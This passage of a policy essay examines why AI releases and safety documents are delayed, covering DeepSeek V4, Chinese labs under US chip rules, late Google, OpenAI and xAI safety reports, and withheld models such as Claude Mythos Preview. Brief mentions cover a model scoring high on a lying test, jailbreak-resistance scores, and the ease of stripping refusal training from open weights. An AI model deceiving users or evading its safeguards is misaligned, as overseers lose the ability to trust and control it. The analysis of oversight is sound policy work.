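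Some of this is true. DeepSeek had rewritten much of its low-level code in TileLang, a programming language less tied to Nvidia's products. EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026), on a local government website, notes that the company had tested one of its main techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. But Yuyuantantian also quoted analysts on Chinese models trained and run entirely on Chinese computers, and V4 was probably not one of them. If the leaked transcript is genuine, Liang told investors that the move to Huawei was unfinished.

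An official claim that a delay was strategic may be a boast rather than a confession. When Iran's president explained why his government had concealed its nuclear work, he was admitting to something that damaged Iran. Yuyuantantian, by contrast, was claiming credit on DeepSeek's behalf, since a patient national strategy sounds much better than a failed training run. An organisation's friends can read too much strategy into a delay, just as its enemies can.

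The launch did not look like part of a careful plan to promote Huawei. DeepSeek warned customers that it could serve only a limited amount of V4-Pro, the larger version, because it lacked advanced chips. It expected the price to fall once Huawei shipped its new Ascend 950 systems in volume later in the year. A company that wanted to show off Huawei's hardware had a good reason to wait a few more months. DeepSeek may instead have had a strategic reason to release V4 sooner, because according to 36Kr it had opened talks with outside investors in mid-April.

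DeepSeek almost certainly chose not to say which chips it used to train V4. McGuire noticed that the company named its training chips in its report on V3 but not in its report on V4. In Dye's model, a sender may stay quiet because it has nothing to report, but DeepSeek must know which chips it used. American officials say it used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called such smuggling "far-fetched". The silence alone can't settle the matter, because while admitting to banned chips could bring American penalties, admitting to any Nvidia chips would have undermined the story that Yuyuantantian wanted to tell.

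Unlike the other details DeepSeek didn't share, the launch date may have been unknown even to the company. Observers who treated DeepSeek as a single secretive mind were likely to miss this difference.

### Late Chinese models in November 2026

By late November 2026, several news stories had linked a new set of delays in Chinese models to a US rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. The United States released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. The evidence for the link varies a lot from company to company.

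Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so, according to two anonymous people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One said this was partly because of better American safeguards against *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The company was now aiming for the end of the year, but the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai did not immediately comment. On 23 November it had released GLM-5.4, an upgrade of a smaller existing model.

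The next day, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) gave a shorter version of the story, in which Z.ai had delayed its model because of the latest restrictions. A rule released on 16 November hardly explains why a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) was not ready that same month. The rule might cause a later delay, but the first report gave a different reason for the existing one. Anyone who read only the second article would have learned the wrong cause, although nobody had set out to mislead them.

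The distillation explanation is plausible but comes from only one person. If that person works for Z.ai, the admission is embarrassing, which makes it somewhat easier to believe. An employee who wanted to protect the company would more likely have blamed Washington's new rule for everything.

Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not yet late. People familiar with the company said that its usual six months between major models could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) estimated that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027. The headline's claim that the model will probably come later is stronger than this conditional forecast, though the article does say that all the details come from insiders.

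Tencent's explanation is the best documented, because its president, Martin Lau, gave it on the record. He told analysts on 18 November that the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would now take longer to train, as reported by Ganglani (2026) in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*. This can be compared with Tencent's normal pace that year of about one major version every two months, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026).

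Like the American officials who warned the OPCW in 2006, Lau announced the slowdown in advance, which makes concealment less likely. But he also gave Tencent an excuse for any later delay, even one with a different cause. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more cautious and said it was "too early at this stage" to know how the rule would affect its Qwen models.

Observers could test the chip explanation by comparing companies. Wei Sun expected Z.ai and Moonshot to suffer most and thought DeepSeek might be better placed, since it uses its computing power efficiently and has some experience with Huawei's chips. Wu told investors that Alibaba's own chips could already train very large models. If the rule is the main cause, DeepSeek and Alibaba should slow down less than Z.ai and Moonshot over the next year. If all four slow down equally, the slowdown probably has another cause, or Alibaba's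 chips are less capable than Wu said.

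## Late and missing safety documents from AI companies

DeepSeek had never promised a date for V4, but most leading AI companies have promised to publish documents about the safety of their models, and some of these documents came out late or not at all. A *safety framework* sets out in advance how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if one proves too dangerous. A *model card*, which some companies call a system card, describes a single model and usually gives the results of its safety tests.

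### What the companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed a set of voluntary promises, reproduced in full in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. They also agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and not to deploy it if they couldn't keep those risks below thresholds set in advance.

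In paragraph VII, the companies promised "public transparency" about how they were carrying out the commitments, with exceptions for dangerous information and some commercial secrets. In paragraph VIII, they promised to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders help to assess the risks. The commitments set a date for the frameworks but none for reports on individual models.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* preserves a copy of the list with some of the dates. The most recent check, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), graded nine companies on 37 published indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table combines these sources for the original 16 signatories.

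| Signatories | Framework | Compared with the deadline of 10 February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Published between September 2023 and May 2024 | Months early |
| Meta, Microsoft | Published on 3 and 8 February 2025 | 7 days and 2 days early |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Naver | Published by March 2025 | On time or a few weeks late |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, finished version on 20 August | 191 days late |
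| IBM, Samsung | Only related documents by December 2025 | About 10 months late by then |
| Inflection AI, Technology Innovation Institute | None by December 2025 | About 10 months late by then |
| Mistral, Z.ai | None by 3 June 2026 | Nearly 16 months late by then |

METR records only whether a company has published its documents and does not endorse their contents. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, compared the companies' conduct with each part of the promise and found that most had fallen short, including Meta, which had published a week early.

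Some of the missing frameworks may have ordinary explanations. The commitments cover only the most advanced models, so a company that doesn't build them may have felt little urgency to publish a framework. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked what "common challenges" such companies faced and what resources would help them. Z.ai does build advanced models, but its chief executive signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, and the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its missing framework therefore probably doesn't reflect a general refusal to discuss safety.

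### Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card and said that the model beat rivals on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a model card was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the card was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google had already run safety tests, was releasing the model in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a card at the production launch. But TIME noted that Google had just given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google also changed the model's label, from preview in April's model card to "Experimental" in a May revision.

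Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had only a brief section on safety, and Google wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". The dangerous-capability results appeared in a 17-page version on 28 April, 34 days after the model's release. A longer report followed in late June.

Critics accused Google of breaking its promises. Nolan and Kahn pointed to three sets of them: the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct, and a 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports on major new models. Google called the accusation "inaccurate", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians repeated the accusation in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, which develops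 Gemini. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and wanted Google to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

The Seoul text sets no date for model reports, so a delay of 22 or even 34 days did not clearly break it. The parliamentarians relied mainly on paragraph VIII, where their case was stronger. In April, Google did not answer when Fortune asked whether AISI had tested the model. In late August, five months after the release, Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after the public did.

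### Bad results, unfinished tests or low priority

Transformer, a news site about AI, complained that without a model card "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations". As in Dye's model, Google may have had no results to report. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google might not have finished its tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the full release.

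Google's later documents help to choose between these. Google said that before the release it had tested whether the model broke content rules, for example by producing harassment. In the revised card of 9 May, it reported fewer violations than for an earlier model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that was timing its disclosures to look good would have published these good results at once. Google took up to three weeks to publish them, which suggests that the delay had little to do with what they showed. It might still have worried that a card with only these results would draw attention to the missing ones, although it eventually published that kind of card.

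The missing results came from tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google's spokesperson did not mention these tests when listing the company's pre-release work, though the list may have been incomplete. In the revised card, Google wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Under its framework, Google tests at intervals and sets an alert threshold well below each critical level, so that a new model shouldn't get from the threshold to the critical level before the next round of tests. Google could therefore release Gemini 2.5 Pro without finishing the dangerous-capability tests and still follow its own rules. Bankston's first guess was probably at least partly right.

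The results were slightly unwelcome. The model had reached no critical level, but it had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and Google planned to test more often. Google published this finding voluntarily after a delay of a few weeks, so it cannot have been very determined to conceal it. It may still have delayed the fuller card to hide the finding, giving customers about a month to get used to the model.

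Low priority explains more of the record. Google wrote on the day it opened the model to free users that it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap", and nobody seems to have made the release wait for the model card. The card would then have been late because Google was in a hurry. In February, OpenAI had likewise released a research tool called Deep Research 22 days before publishing its safety report. Google could also be prompt, as Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026, the day the model came out.

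Google's silence about AISI is harder to explain this way. Somebody at the company knew whether it had shared the model, and the answer was awkward but required no further work. The silence may well have been strategic. But the spokesperson may not have known the answer, as China's diplomats probably didn't in 2007, or Google may have agreed with AISI to keep the testing confidential.

### GPT-4.1 and xAI's framework

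OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and did not intend to publish one. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). In May the company added that the model introduced no new modalities or ways of interacting with it (*OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*).

Observers knew that OpenAI had chosen to leave out the card, so they only had to judge whether its reason was good. Test scores mostly support that reason. In the revised Gemini card, Google listed GPT-4.1 at 66 per cent on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's o3, which came out two days after GPT-4.1, at 83 per cent. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1 as a substantial improvement on its earlier model GPT-4o in some kinds of programming. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o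 had found certain risks, which the company judged to be below its threshold. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

OpenAI's other behaviour doesn't fit very well with a wish to hide bad results. It published a safety report for o3 within about a day of release, although a more capable model is more likely to produce alarming results. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and GPT-4.1 had at least one weak score that a system card might have included. When the model reached ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on resisting human-written attempts to get round its safeguards. On StrongReject, an academic test of the same ability, it scored only 0.23, behind o3 and the small model GPT-4o-mini.

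xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late with its framework rather than a model card. For the Paris summit it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article about The Midas Project's findings. xAI then set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the finished version and missed it, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. AIChief's *Elon Musk’s xAI Fails to Deliver Promised AI Safety Report* notes that the company gave no official explanation. xAI (2025) published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline.

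A framework contains rules rather than test results, so xAI had no bad result to hide in it. The company might have wanted to avoid committing itself before it released more models, but this is less likely because it read its rules so loosely that it had little reason to fear publishing them. The new framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and said that the limit did not apply to that model.

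Low priority again seems the better explanation. xAI (2025) had a revised framework ready by 30 December, two days before a California law made frameworks compulsory. Having the August text to work from made the task easier, but xAI also had a legal reason to finish on time.

### Why an ordinary cause is not an excuse

Whether a company broke its promise is a separate question from why it acted as it did. Of the three companies, OpenAI acted most deliberately, yet it is the hardest to accuse of breaking the Seoul commitments, which define frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. xAI may only have been slow, but it missed two dates it had agreed to. Google's late card was probably a by-product, but it is hard to see how the company was complying with paragraph VIII while it left the question about AISI unanswered for five months.

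A missing safety document can also mean different things for different companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither DeepSeek nor Mistral has published a safety framework, but only Mistral had promised one.

People who rely on a safety document are equally uninformed whether the company hid it or never got round to writing it. In paragraph VI of the Seoul commitments, the companies also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to assessing and reducing risks. If a company releases a model before an understaffed team has finished assessing it, the shortage of staff is part of the broken promise. This argument is weaker when the tests were finished but nobody had time to write them up, because paragraph VI doesn't clearly cover writing up results. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a signatory of the parliamentarians' letter, asked how much of Google's investment was going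 into public safety and how much into computing power.

As in the deterrence game described earlier, forgiving every delay would also encourage more delays. If a company could always excuse delays by saying its safety team was small, it would have a reason to keep the team small.

One objection to treating honest lateness as harshly as concealment is that a company may then promise less next time, or publish a thin document on the due date. Companies have been promising less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Competition probably contributed more to this than criticism of late documents did. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't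 make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

The objection is a reason to respond differently to different causes of delay, but the company has still missed its deadline. Intent should affect how far critics trust the company's next document and how severe a penalty should be. Critics can demand the missing document, an explanation and a new date without accusing anyone of hiding something. The parliamentarians' three demands would have made sense whatever Google's motives were. xAI could have announced before 10 May that it needed until August and explained why, much as American officials warned the OPCW years ahead that they would be late.

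### What the law now requires

Since January 2026, companies have had legal deadlines as well as voluntary ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. The main deadlines are:

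| Document | California | EU Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report on a new model | Public, no later than the release | To the EU's AI Office by the release, or up to 15 working days later in some cases |
| Changed framework | Public, within 30 days, with reasons | To the AI Office within 5 working days |
| Report of a serious incident | To the authorities within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | To the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

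New York has passed a similar law that gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

California's law settles some of the arguments of 2025. It defines a frontier model mainly by the amount of computation used to train it, so a company can't avoid publishing a report by deciding that its model isn't advanced enough. It also can't avoid one by calling a publicly available model "experimental". A developer that fails to publish can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything. Good faith is a defence only against a separate charge of making misleading statements.

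The EU Code gives more weight to intent. A company gets the extra 15 working days only if it sends an interim report straight away and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Had this rule applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the extension would have run out on 15 April, the day before Google published the model's first card.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the Code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined but still has to obey the AI Act. Signatories send their documents to the AI Office and don't have to publish them in full, so public silence is weaker evidence that a document doesn't exist in Europe than it is in California. Mistral, for example, may have given regulators a framework that nobody else has seen.

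Disputes continue over what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google told The Midas Project that the existing risk evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in which case the public had used the new model for seven days before its card appeared. Google may have been avoiding a report, or two product teams may have had different launch dates. The law's deadline is the same under either explanation, but someone still has to establish which model people were using.

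A document published on time can also contain very little. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it. Gallagher says this framework is much thinner than the company's existing voluntary policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, but both documents are public, so readers can compare them.

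## AI models held back from release

Companies have also held back whole models and said they chose to wait out of caution. Anthropic did this in 2022 with its first chatbot, Claude, and in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI did it in 2025 with a model it planned to give away. Sceptics suspected that the companies instead lacked computing power, had fallen behind a competitor or wanted publicity.

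### When a delay counts as a signal

Any company can claim to be careful, but a careless one would be unwilling to send a costly signal of care. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts the costs of such signals by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | Example for an AI company |
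| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to have every model tested before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a testing laboratory |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Paying outside inspectors every year |
| Reducible costs | Now | The sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | A deposit that a third party returns if the company keeps its promise |

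In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a sender more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. Quek also notes that a sender who can stop incurring installment costs may need a binding promise to make the signal believable.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender suffers a loss if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well, but a company bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down.

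A delay signals restraint only if outsiders know the company has a model it isn't releasing, the company is able to release it, and waiting requires a sacrifice that a careless company wouldn't make. Observers may see a signal even when these conditions aren't met. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that anything a company visibly does can influence what others believe about it, even if the company didn't mean to communicate anything.

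### Claude in 2022

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic published its explanation the following March, when it had begun to deploy Claude, and said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

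Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later talked more about competition. He told Perrigo in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race. He suspected that he had been right but called it "not totally clear-cut". In February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that the delay had probably gained the world a few months. If he held the model back to avoid a race, the delay was strategic, because it was meant to affect competitors, but its purpose was benign.

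*Decoding Intentions* presented Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude as a costly signal. It argued that by waiting until another company had a similar product, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost. Quek's warning applies because Anthropic could stop losing that revenue at any time by releasing Claude.

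The signal was hard to see while Anthropic was holding Claude back, because few people outside the field knew that Claude existed. The signal also depends on how much Anthropic expected to lose when it decided to wait, which outsiders don't know. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but that is the cost in hindsight. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and its success surprised even the company.

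Anthropic may also have delayed Claude's release for ordinary reasons. It had about 50 employees and might have struggled to serve a popular chatbot. Money may also have influenced when the delay ended. FTX, the cryptocurrency firm through which Sam Bankman-Fried had invested $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, and a public product would have helped to attract new investors. Some people in the AI safety community guessed that OpenAI staff had heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT. If they were right, holding Claude back did not prevent the race.

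Toner sat on OpenAI's board when *Decoding Intentions* came out in October 2023. The report compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic and used the company's GPT-4 system card as an example of a less successful signal. According to Futurism's summary of a New York Times story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in an email that he had reprimanded Toner. He said the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

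*Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Toner said on a podcast that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. OpenAI did not respond to Hetzner's request for comment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* gives a similar account, which the New Yorker got from a source familiar with the events. The board dismissed Altman in November, but he returned within five days.

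Toner had written the report as a researcher, mainly for policymakers. Altman could reasonably worry about how regulators would read it even if he didn't think she meant to harm OpenAI. But she also told the podcast that the directors had been discussing firing him before the dispute, so the report was at most one cause of his dismissal.

She also described how under-attribution can happen. She said that whenever the directors raised a concern, Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that four of them stopped believing him only after years of this. This is only her side. Still, when one person gives a series of convenient explanations, they are less likely to all be true than any one of them is.

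### OpenAI's open-weight model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download and run. On 10 June Altman wrote on X that the model needed more time because his researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and could not take the model back once it was out.

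Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight model, on the day OpenAI postponed its own for the second time. Some commentators suspected that OpenAI did not want to launch something weaker. A shortage of computing power to serve OpenAI's model was a less likely reason, since users could run it on their own machines.

OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August. It also published a study in which its researchers trained the larger one to be better at biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user could achieve. Even after this training, the model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

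The study fits Altman's explanation, but it doesn't show that the tests caused the delay or that Kimi K2 had no influence. If his explanation is right, the delay was a by-product of the decision to test more. OpenAI at least held the model back until it was satisfied with the tests, whereas Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready. But the second postponement delayed a free product by only about three weeks, so a careless company that wanted time to catch up with Moonshot could easily have done the same and given the same reason.

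### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company called it "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Microsoft, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, the aim was to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had similar models.

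Altman called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). In Index.vn's fuller quotation, he said some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people". Altman was a competitor, and he had himself cited safety when he postponed OpenAI's model nine months earlier. But the suspicion extended beyond competitors. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* acknowledged that AI companies' warnings about their own products can sound like hype. Its writer, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, therefore asked outside experts. One of them, Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary".

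Others thought Anthropic lacked the resources to run the model for everyone. Pyke (2026), in *Too Dangerous to Release*, raised this possibility within a week of the announcement, and AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback* attributed a similar view to software developers. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* concluded that limited computing power may have slowed the model's release, but safety was shaping the final decision.

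The terms of access are mixed evidence that Anthropic held the model back because it lacked computing power. WaveSpeed reports that Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million of free use, which seems odd for a company short of it. But that figure uses Anthropic's own high prices, $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output, and serving a few partners would take less capacity than serving the public. On the other hand, a company that only wanted to limit demand could have raised the price or made customers queue, without publishing 244 pages about the model's dangers.

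WaveSpeed quotes Anthropic as saying in April that it eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". Anthropic then developed Claude Fable, a version with safeguards that block or limit risky uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos is available only to organisations the company has vetted. The two should cost about the same to run, so computing costs can't be the reason Anthropic still restricts Mythos.

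That is good evidence that safety is the reason for the restriction now, but weaker evidence that it was the reason in April. Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third of what Mythos Preview did, as one would expect if the first version was expensive to run. Anthropic may have restricted it for both safety and cost.

US export controls also made delays harder to interpret. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 was unavailable, and later that it had restored access for some American organisations with the government's approval. An observer who attributed the weeks in between to extra caution by Anthropic would have mistaken the government's decision for the company's.

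The announcement made the decision easy to see, but the publicity also made up for some of the revenue Anthropic gave up. Anthropic also kept the benefit of using such models itself, since withholding a model from customers limits sales and misuse, but the developer can still use it to build the next one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes two internal models that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, one of them somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and meant only for internal use.

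### How a shortage can look like restraint

A company without the computing power to serve many customers loses little by holding a model back. Suppose a cautious company would hold back a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time, while a careless one would do so 60 per cent of the time if it lacked computing power and 5 per cent of the time if it had plenty.

An observer who is undecided about whether a company is cautious sees it hold a model back. If the observer thinks a careless company would have a 10 per cent chance of being short of computing power, the delay raises their estimate that this company is cautious to 88 per cent. If they put that chance at 70 per cent, their estimate rises to only 65 per cent.

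A competitor that overestimates a rival's chip shortage will dismiss real restraint, and may hurry because it expects the rival to launch as soon as more chips arrive. If it underestimates the shortage, it may mistake the delay for caution and relax, only for the rival to launch once it has the chips. For example, observers could have mistaken DeepSeek's long silence before V4 for patience.

Whether a company chose to delay matters less for safety than for judging the company. Toner called a pause by OpenAI in August 2026 a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that pacing AI meant companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to. Extra weeks of testing are useful even if a chip shortage caused the delay, but a company that had no choice may not wait next time.

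A company can make its future restraint more predictable by binding itself in advance. In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability without strong enough safeguards. TBPN Digest (2026) reports that the company loosened this policy in February 2026, citing competition and the lack of federal rules. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". Six weeks later it held back Mythos Preview. That decision is slightly better evidence of what Anthropic wanted than it would have been under the stricter policy, but outsiders now have more reason to doubt that the company will keep its next promise under competition.

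A company that holds back one model may also be unable to hold back another without losing too much business. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we’re just going to lose and stop existing as a company". Rosenstock raises the same difficulty for signals in general, since those that require little sacrifice are easy to fake and those that require a lot may be incompatible with commercial success.

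### Restraint between governments

Governments may find it even harder to prove their restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if AI gave it an overwhelming advantage. Rivals who did not believe this might attack first, as they might under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

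Suppose an aggressive government would gain 100 from using such an advantage. If it has already spent 30 on showing restraint, it can't recover the 30, so using the advantage still leaves it 100 better off than not using it. It would gladly spend 30 to avoid being attacked first, so the expense doesn't distinguish it from a peaceful government. Patell and Guest show that installment costs fail for the same reason. Revenue lost by withholding a model is a cost of this sort, so it would do little to reassure a frightened rival.

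A promise works better if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. With a penalty of 30, the aggressive government would make the promise, wait, break it and keep 70. With a penalty of 100 or more, it would gain nothing by breaking it. In the basic version of the model, aggressive and peaceful governments both make the promise, so rivals don't learn which kind they face but are safe either way.

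A penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with an overwhelming advantage might not care about its reputation abroad. A fine that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Officials also leave office, and those who stay may want different things once they have more power.

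Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the governments would have to agree on how many chips were enough, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force.

A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further by making the attack impossible. Developers might, for example, build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities. Rivals would then have to check the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. The second task is much harder, as it is with undeclared chemical weapons. Developers also can't yet make AI systems refuse dangerous requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo its refusal training.

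Weaker measures may be enough if rivals are only uncertain. In the earlier example of a laboratory that stops publishing, the estimated chance of a bid for dominance rose to about 14 per cent, above the 10 per cent threshold for sabotage. New evidence would bring the estimate back below 10 per cent even if a harmless project were only one and a half times as likely as a real bid to produce it. Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures, such as regular diplomacy and giving Congress more say over first strikes.

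They warn that some measures could backfire. New rules for AI-derived weapons, for example, might lead others to think that such weapons are close. A withheld model could alarm a rival in the same way. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. Someone who thinks this way could see Mythos Preview as a hacking tool that the United States was keeping for itself, especially as Project Glasswing began with American organisations. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, which may have eased such suspicions a little.

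## Slow American decisions on chip exports

Outsiders can misjudge the American government's delays in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules on which AI chips American companies may sell to China and decides their licence applications. The government left a gap in its first chip controls in 2022 and took a year to close it. In the summer of 2025 it promised licences to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but issued none for more than three weeks.

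### The year of the A800 and H800

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on processing power and one on interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Gregory Allen, who studies export controls at the think tank CSIS, later told the House science committee in *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025) that officials knew Nvidia could no longer sell China its best chip, the A100, or the coming H100. They thought Chinese buyers would have to make do with the V100, from 2017. Nvidia could still design a chip that stayed under one of the limits, but officials assumed this would take years.

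Nvidia had a quicker way because it already built its chips with small fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off a faulty part. It blew fuses on A100s to reduce their interconnect speed without changing their processing power, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

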